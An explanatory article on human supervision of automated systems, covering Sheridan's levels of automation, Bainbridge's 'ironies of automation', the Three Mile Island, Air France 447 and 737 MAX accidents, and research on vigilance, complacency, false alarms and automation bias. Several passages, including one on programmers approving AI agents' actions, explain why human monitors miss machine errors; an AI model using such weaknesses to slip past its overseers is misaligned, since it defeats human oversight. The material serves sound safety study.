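# Human control of highly complex automated systems and the limits of operator oversight

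## What does a person still do when a complex system runs itself?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it run and occasionally steps in, while a computer handles the continuous control. Pilots, power-station crews and chemical plant staff have worked this way for decades. Drivers of partly automated cars now do too, as do programmers who give long tasks to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to work through many steps with little direction. The operator is the person responsible for the running system. The usual legal term is human oversight, which means that somebody watches the system, judges what it does and can stop it or reverse its actions.

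The idea of supervisory control came out of space flight. The engineer Thomas Sheridan was interested in spacecraft so distant that signals take minutes or hours to arrive, according to *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Nobody on the ground can steer such a craft in real time, so he proposed putting part of the control on board. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, described in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984). A supervisor gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries.

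Suppose a reactor in a chemical plant has to stay at a certain temperature. Under manual control, an operator reads the thermometer and turns the coolant valve. Under supervisory control, a computer does both, and Sheridan and Hennessy divide the operator's remaining work into five tasks. Planning is deciding what the plant should do and when to shut it down. Instructing is giving those decisions to the computer, for example as target temperatures. Monitoring is checking that the automatic operation is satisfactory and adjusting the targets slightly. Intervening is interrupting the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand. Learning is using experience to plan better next time. The operator alternates between monitoring and small adjustments at very short intervals, but may take a long time to apply a lesson to the next plan. Sheridan's *Automation*,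 a short undated statement, lists six tasks, adding diagnosis of the problem between monitoring and intervening.

The division of labour between operators and automation varies by plant and by fault. In the nuclear stations that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, extreme abnormalities electronically trigger the main safeguards, including the injection of high-pressure coolant. The crew then takes the follow-up actions, and it handles the whole response to less threatening failures. In every version, the operator sees and acts on the process through the computer, and cannot be aware of everything happening at once.

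### How much the machine does

The most important difference between such arrangements is whether a person must approve each action before the system takes it (a human *in the loop*) or the system acts unless a person intervenes (a human *on the loop*). People also use these terms more loosely, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that "in the loop" often implies a safety that nobody has shown.

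In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) offered a finer, ten-level scale. The table paraphrases Sheridan's 1992 version, as Hawley and colleagues report it, and adds the operator's role at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
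| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Offers a shortlist | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one action | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approves |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed time | Can veto within that time |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Reads the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
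| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | Waits for a report |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the operator | None |

The human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Level 7 still allows some oversight if the operator can undo what the machine has done.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system can operate at different levels on the scale. Hawley and colleagues write that in both wars against Iraq, crews used Patriot against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode with an operator monitoring it, which is roughly level 6 or 7. Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, presumably nearer level 5. A crew that switches from semi-automatic to automatic hands control to the computer for that engagement.

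A single number for the level of automation leaves out important differences, though, because a machine can do most of one part of a job and little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. In Patriot, the radar finds an object, software classifies it, further logic selects the engagement and a missile leaves the launcher. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot destroyed its targets but also fired on friendly forces unacceptably often, above all in the 2003 war, and they blame misclassified tracks. So the fault lay in analysis, one stage before the decision that the operator was there to supervise, and the power to veto a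 launch is little help to an operator who has only the wrong label to go by.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, but whether it can serve as one is disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting how well people and automation performed. The model's levels and stages are a good vocabulary for describing a system, but it is much less clear that a designer can use them to predict how well an operator will perform.

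How well operators perform depends heavily on what they know when they act. This knowledge is usually called *situation awareness*. According to Hawley and colleagues, the engineer Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. At the reactor, that would mean reading a rising temperature, recognising that the coolant flow has dropped, and foreseeing how soon the vessel will overheat. An operator can do the first without the other two. Operators do all three in the course of turning the valve by hand, but may not if they only watch a computer turn it.

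### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used this difference to make a general argument that automation can enlarge the problems of the human operator where its designers expected to remove them. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her five-page paper is mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge starts from a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and wants them out of the system. The designer automates every task he or she can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Often nobody has given much thought to supporting the person who must do them. Bainbridge adds that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble, though she concedes that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them.

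The operator still has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced who can.

Taking over manually requires practice. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. These skills decay without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Such an operator has to wait to see what each action does, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. A plant that needs a manual takeover probably has something wrong with it, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than usual, but both are unlikely.

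An operator who takes over also needs to understand the process and know its current state. When a fault is unfamiliar, the operator has to invent a strategy, which requires a thorough understanding of the process. People recall such understanding easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom theory is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. To learn the current state of the process, manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who is monitoring an automated plant and has to act at once has no time for this, and must decide on minimal information.

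Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and somebody must then notice when the alarm is broken. Managers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

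Bainbridge last considers computers that make decisions. A company installs one because it can make them faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable in some general way. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

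She also saw how the job affected operators. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought skill was valuable to operators partly because it let them know they could take over if they had to. Without that knowledge, the job is very boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire the abilities they need to handle that responsibility.

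### Which parts can evidence test?

Much of this is empirical psychology, and experiments could show it to be wrong or exaggerated. This includes the claims about the loss of manual skill, the half-hour limit on watching, the weakness of classroom teaching and the time it takes to build up a picture of the plant. Each is a matter of degree. Detection can decline during a watch without becoming impossible, and a skill that fades in a month poses a different problem from one that lasts ten years. The prediction about later generations of operators can also be tested, but only once those operators are working.

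Other steps in the argument hold regardless of experimental results. If designers automate everything they can, operators are by definition left with the tasks that designers could not automate, although whether those tasks make a bad job has to be found out case by case. An alarm that monitors the machine also needs monitoring, and so does any further alarm added to monitor it.

Operators can often check a decision without making it again, so Bainbridge's "impossible task" argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. An operator who could never work out the best schedule for a refinery can still see that the computer's schedule sends oil to a tank that is closed for repair. People can check a machine when they have information it lacks, when a bad result is easy to recognise, or when there is time to look afterwards. Bainbridge also suggests that the computer could make decisions using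 methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. The owner then gives up some of the performance that justified the computer.

Where none of those conditions holds, her argument implies that a human checker will add little or do harm, which can be tested. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and combining the two hurt performance when the AI was the stronger partner but improved it when the AI was not. This is roughly what one would expect if people cannot tell which of a superior machine's decisions to overrule. The review does not settle the question for a reactor or an airliner, where the operator is there for the rare disaster, because an average over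 many ordinary decisions could miss the one intervention that justified having an operator.

### Where the argument gives way

Bainbridge thought some automated systems avoided this problem. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down, so no one has to take over in a hurry. If a failure runs its course within seconds and without warning, as can happen in a pressurised-water reactor, even an operator who fully understood the state of the plant would act too late, so the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If a plant can safely be left alone for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is wrong.

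The hard cases are systems, such as an aircraft in flight, that cannot simply stop and that fail too fast for long deliberation but slowly enough for a person to make a difference. For these, Bainbridge recommends practice. Operators might control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impossible, train on simulators. Responses drilled until they are automatic can give operators more time in an emergency, provided that the practice is frequent, the simulator is realistic and the designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category.

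That last condition is hard to meet, because no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of. Training for unknown faults must therefore teach general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies drilled operators in following written procedures and then relied on their intelligence when the procedures didn't cover a problem. Operators get some practice at solving problems during normal work if alarms are frequent, but none if the plant almost never needs them to intervene, so the most successful automation may require the most spending on training.

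## What happened in three accidents where operators lost control?

Bainbridge wrote about operators in general, while the official reports on Three Mile Island, Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes describe particular operators. The reports are detailed enough to compare what each machine did with what its operators saw, believed and did. Each accident involved a fault that other crews had already encountered and survived.

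### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reconstructed the next few hours almost minute by minute in *The Need for Change* (1979).

In this type of reactor, water flows through the core under enough pressure to stop it boiling, then gives up its heat in the steam generators. A tank of water and steam called the pressuriser maintains the pressure. When the feedwater stopped, the reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened. Eight seconds after the first pump failed, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 per cent of the reactor's previous heat output,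 so the core needed cooling.

The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A lamp in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The four men on duty took this to mean that the valve had closed. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons left the cooling system, more than a third of its capacity. Some of that went through a drain line the operators were deliberately using.

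The crew cut back the emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure had automatically started two of these pumps, which poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute. That was the right response, but the crew judged how much water was in the system by the level in the pressuriser, which was rising. Their training had taught them not to let the system fill completely, because the pressure is then hard to control. So one operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water in the reactor soon began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser, which raised the level further. Instruments showed the temperature and pressure, which together meant that the water was boiling, but none showed the boiling directly. The commission concluded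 that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the pumps alone.

Plenty of other evidence pointed to a leak. The pipe leading from the relief valve reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was usually close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening at the start. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. Soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the crew turned them off to protect them.

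More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust told the commission. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. In a second fault, closed valves kept emergency feedwater out of the steam generators for eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed.

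Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak. It is not clear whose idea this was. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve on a conference call shortly after 6:00. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor from the next shift suggested closing it, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to do. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water, and the operators did not restore a sustained flow of emergency water until 8:26.

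The accident severely damaged the reactor, but the building and the cooling system held most of the radioactive material. The commission expected either no additional cancer deaths or too few to detect, and judged the main health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress.

Other investigators had blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it found that their training, procedures and control room had left them badly prepared. Nobody had programmed the training simulator to reproduce the conditions they faced. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in huge pipes, which automatic equipment has to handle, and had paid much less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and require human judgement. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, testified that his colleagues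 had thought of the operator as "a force for good". They assumed operators could only improve a situation, so they did not plan for a crew that would turn off the emergency cooling.

### Air France 447, 2009

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders, which France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, used to establish what happened in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

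The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. (UTC), and two co-pilots took over at 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the flight controls changed from *normal law* to *alternate law*. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers also stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose much of their lift. The form of alternate law that applied that night lacked this protection.

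The aircraft was not yet in serious trouble. BEA's simulation indicates that if the co-pilot who was flying had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed height. Instead, the co-pilot made large stick movements to control the roll and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

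The other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and noticed the change of control law. He read out messages from the central display, but none indicated that the speed readings disagreed, and neither man called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. He told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display recovered after 29 seconds. The one on the flying pilot's side took longer, partly because his colleague had switched its data source to try to help.

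At 2:10:51 the stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", began to sound, and it continued without a break for 54 seconds. To recover from a stall, a pilot must lower the nose. The flying pilot applied full power and kept raising the nose. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning, so BEA had to infer how they interpreted it. It had already sounded briefly twice, which may have made it seem unreliable. A different alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. Guidance bars on the flying pilot's display had reappeared and were indicating that he should raise the nose. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began, he said he had the impression "we have speed", and he then tried to extend the speedbrakes.

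The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and its wings met the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. The system needed angle readings to give a stall warning, but it was designed to reject them whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by wrongly pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. The captain, who had missed the start of the emergency, did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

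The BEA listed the iced probes, the inappropriate control movements and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes, but it also criticised the aviation industry's assumptions about pilots. The industry expected a crew that lost its speed readings to steady the aircraft, diagnose the problem and then find the right procedure. If the crew is too surprised to manage the first step, it can't manage the others either. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude in an aircraft. Their stall training had consisted of a few low-altitude exercises in which they knew the warning was coming. This fits Bainbridge's argument about unused skills, though these two pilots had hardly had the chance to acquire this skill.

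### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

In the first two accidents, the automation had already shut down the reactor or handed control to the pilots when the operators made matters worse. On the 737 MAX, an automated function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft towards the ground. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one.

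On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain's sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the first officer's. The captain's control column shook from lift-off to warn of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes, and the first officer had to ask an air traffic controller how high they were. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, a sensible response to what he could see, but the first officer took more than a minute to find it.

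MCAS works only when the wing flaps are retracted. They were retracted at 6:25:27, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for two seconds to push the nose down. The captain brought the nose back up with his trim control, which also moves the stabiliser. Seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. KNKT's chronology lists 21 of these activations in a little over five minutes, and the crew countered every one. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist aloud and answering a controller who kept giving them new headings. The pilots reported a "flight control problem" but did not know about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

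At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT records his reply, "I have control", but no discussion of the trim. The first officer also countered MCAS, but mostly with much shorter inputs than the captain's. In less than a minute the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, and by the end he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied that it was OK. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was at little more than 3,000 feet and descending at over 10,000 feet a minute. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737* records that all 189 people on board died.

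KNKT found that nine factors contributed to the Lion Air crash (Nuralam, 2019, *KNKT Reveals Factors Contributing to Lion Air Crash*). It examined the assumptions used to certify MCAS about how soon a crew would recognise a failure and react to it, and whether pilots would trim away the resulting forces. The investigators concluded that false assumptions about pilots' responses had combined with design flaws and regulatory lapses (*Lion Air crash investigators fault*, 2019). A pilot may well recognise an unexpected nose-down movement quickly if nothing else is wrong, but the Lion Air crew had to recognise it while the same bad sensor also made the column shake and the instruments disagree.

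Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Wrong readings from a sensor had again caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, and Boeing redesigned how the sensors work with MCAS.

Investigators disagreed sharply about this second crash. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) reports that the head of the Ethiopian investigation blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the system's problems early. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* says the Ethiopian investigators gave MCAS alone as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) replied that the sensor had lost its vane, most likely when it hit a bird, and that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before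 the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the board thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. BEA also thought the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the pilots' role in the accident.

The American argument shows that telling airlines about the function was not enough to prevent a second crash, but it is less convincing as a defence of the design. A procedure may work whenever a crew carries it out in time. However, the design was certified on the assumption that crews would do so, and two crashes gave good reason to doubt that assumption.

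### How the accidents compare

| | Three Mile Island | Air France 447 | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operators could not see | That the relief valve was open | That the computers had rejected the speed readings | That MCAS existed |
| Misleading feedback | A lamp that showed the command; a rising water level | A stall warning that stopped during the stall | Stall and airspeed warnings from a faulty sensor |
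| Time available | More than two hours before serious core damage | Under a minute before the aircraft left its safe range of flight | About eleven minutes from lift-off |
| Assumption about people | Operators can only improve matters | Pilots will steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault | Pilots will recognise the fault and react quickly |

Lack of time only partly explains these accidents. Bainbridge thought several minutes could be enough for a diagnosis, but the operators at Three Mile Island had far longer and still did not make one. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at 4:45, was as puzzled as the crew because he had never seen a high pressuriser level together with low pressure. More time helps operators if they get new information or a new idea, and for two hours at Three Mile Island they got neither. On flight 447, by contrast, even a correct diagnosis would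 probably have been too late after the first minute or two.

The accidents also differ in whether the operators should have overruled the machine. At Three Mile Island, the operators should have left the automatic pumps running. The Lion Air captain was right to resist MCAS, and needed a way to stop it permanently. On flight 447, the autopilot had already disconnected, so there was nothing to overrule, and the best response was to do very little. A general rule to trust the automation would have prevented the Three Mile Island accident but made the Lion Air crash happen sooner. Operators need to know which of these situations they are in, and in all three accidents the displays made that harder.

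### The crews who coped

These accidents are a poor basis for judging operators in general. Investigators spend years on a crash, but an operator who notices and corrects a fault may leave only a line in a logbook. Accident reports are therefore good evidence of how operators can fail, but they can't show how often operators fail or whether a system would be safer without them.

BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. On one of them, a reading stayed invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on flight 447. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of flight, and every crew got the autopilot working again. This shows that the fault itself was survivable, but it doesn't give a success rate, because BEA included only flights with enough data.

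These crews mostly held the aircraft's attitude steady or descended. BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The designers' planned response had therefore failed repeatedly before flight 447, but because each flight ended safely, the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities concluded that the procedure was keeping the risk under control.

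The closest parallel to flight 447 is a TAM flight on 12 November 2003, which BEA describes separately because it had no report from the crew. Ice blocked at least two of the A330's Pitot probes at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots made much the same mistake as the pilots of flight 447 and pulled the nose up, one of them moving the stick as far as it would go. The stall warning sounded several times, but these pilots responded by pushing the nose firmly down. The flying was rough, and over four minutes the apparent weight of the people on board ranged from almost twice normal to below zero. The aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet, and the crew kept control. The recordings do not show why the pilots believed the warning.

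People can also fail to learn from a successful recovery. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another American nuclear plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also interfered with the emergency water, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. The President's Commission found that no new instructions had reached other plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

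Mechanics installed the faulty sensor before the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. Another crew had similar problems on that flight but landed safely, according to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). Their entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody repaired the fault before flight 610 took off.

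## Why do people miss the mistakes of a system they are watching?

At Three Mile Island and on flight 447, the operators overlooked or misread evidence that was in front of them. Psychologists have studied such failures since the Second World War and describe three different processes. *Vigilance decrement* means that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. *Complacency* means checking a machine less than is warranted because it has been reliable. *Automation bias* means following a machine's output, or failing to act because it gave no alert, when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. A break may restore an operator whose attention has faded after an hour at a screen, but it will not help a well-rested operator who has stopped checking the machine, or who checks and believes it anyway.

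### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Academies volume *Workload Transition*, reports that they missed more blips as a flight went on, despite thorough training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

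*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes Mackworth's laboratory version of a monitoring job. For two hours, observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps across a plain white background and had to spot its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

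This decline is milder than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests. An observer who began by catching 90 signals in 100 would still catch about 81 after 30 minutes. That loss is serious if one missed signal can wreck a plant, but the observer is still useful.

A lower detection rate may mean that people see less, or that they see as much as before but want more evidence before they report a signal. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as detections. An observer's sensitivity, d′, equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals that the observer reports, F is the share of uneventful moments that the observer wrongly reports as signals, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose that during a watch H falls from 90% to 80% and F falls from 5% to 2%. The observer now misses twice as many signals, but d′ barely changes,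 from 2.93 to 2.90. The criterion, β, which measures how strong the evidence must be before the observer reports a signal, rises from 1.7 to 5.8.

According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, observers in many experiments become more cautious about reporting signals, perhaps because they learn during the watch how rare the signals are. A true loss of sensitivity seems to occur mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, a fast stream of events or a lot to remember. More recent experiments that Hemmerich and colleagues review also point to growing caution, together with brief lapses of attention. This is moderately encouraging for employers, because operators' expectations are easier to change than their sensitivity to signals. People who train with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals become rare.

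Researchers disagree about why performance falls. Overload theories hold that close watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The decline is often steeper when the task is harder, and lack of sleep makes it worse. Underload theories hold that watching is so monotonous that the mind wanders. People report more stray thoughts as a watch goes on, and they perform better when researchers make the task more varied. Early underload theories attributed the decline to low arousal in the brain, but that could not explain why people find watching tiring and stressful, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) points out.

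Experiments disagree about whether people watching complicated displays detect fewer signals as time passes. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, and their detection began to fall from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers missed many signals throughout. One possible compromise is that people do best with a moderate load. An experiment has found this, but the result does not always replicate. Another theory is that people's mental resources stay constant but their control over them weakens, so more of their attention drifts to other thoughts. This theory has some early support but few tests.

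High stakes don't reliably keep people alert. Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where researchers impose dull tasks that have no consequences. He is supported by one study in which people reading mammograms did not become less sensitive to signs of cancer over time. But researchers have found that vigilance declines among drivers of automated cars in realistic conditions, and in surveillance and military monitoring.

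### When the machine is usually right

Mackworth's observers had only their own eyes. Most operators have a machine that does much of the watching for them.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people notice an automated system's failures less often when its reliability is constant than when it varies. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. In some conditions the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. In others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability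 was constant than when it varied.

When participants only had to monitor the automation, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The people with the least to do performed best, which is evidence against boredom being the main danger and makes extra work a risky remedy for it. In one of the constant-reliability conditions, the automation was consistently poor, so a good record cannot be the whole explanation for missed failures. People may see little reason to keep checking a machine whose reliability doesn't change.

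In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency in terms of attention. Operators with several tasks shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites that review for the finding that complacency gets worse as workload rises.

Jon McNeill, then the president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote in an email that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). Autopilot was driving well enough for him to become absorbed in emails and calls.

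A missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, because the definition depends on how much checking was warranted. An operator with three tasks ought to look less often at the one a reliable machine is handling, since watching it constantly would mean neglecting the other two. To call the operator complacent, an investigator has to show that the operator could have divided their attention better, given what they knew at the time about the machine's reliability and the consequences of a failure. Investigators can easily skip this step after an accident because they already know which task needed watching.

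### Why ignoring an alarm can be reasonable

Operators also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call this disuse and say that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often balance false alarms against missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of cases without a fault. In 100,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

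| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. The alarm makes few errors of either kind, but sound cases so outnumber faulty ones that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 999 false alarms. To make half of the alarms real, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% without missing any more faults.

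With these numbers, an operator finds one fault for every 11 alarms investigated. Investigating is worthwhile if missing a fault would do more harm than carrying out 11 investigations, as it certainly would in a nuclear reactor. It may not be worthwhile if the fault is minor and each investigation takes the operator away from urgent work. So ignoring alarms can be rational, but only when the stakes are low or checking is burdensome. The same calculation applies to a programmer who has to approve an AI agent's actions when nearly all of them are harmless.

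Often, most of the alarms that people monitor are false. Conklin and colleagues cite research that found between 85% and 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings were invalid, and a report of as many as 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care. They also cite the security company Vectra AI, which reports that corporate security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and consider 83% to be false. Staff learn which types of alert are almost always harmless and stop reading them. This saves time on most days, but nobody looks when a real attack or emergency sets off the same alert.

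William Zewe, the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island, discounted the high temperature of the relief valve's pipe. The pipe had so often been hot before the accident that heat was only weak evidence of a leak. His inference was reasonable based on the pipe alone, but he missed the leak because he did not consider the temperature together with the other signs.

The table also shows why people trust a silent alarm so much. When no alarm sounds, there is a fault in only 1 case in 98,902. An operator who relaxes when the alarm is quiet will be right for years, and will have no practice at noticing a fault the alarm misses.

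### Following wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues describe two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine has not alerted them, and an error of commission when they do what the machine wrongly recommends. People who missed failures in the 1993 flight simulation made errors of omission. If the guidance bars led the pilot flying on flight 447 to raise the nose, that was an error of commission.

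Errors of omission are a particular worry with AI that reads medical scans, because it may leave out something it can detect. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave AI models written radiology cases that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding. The models nearly always mentioned the life-threatening finding when asked to report everything important. When they were asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in only 8% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four models, in 53%. A doctor who read only such a work-up would not know that anything was missing.

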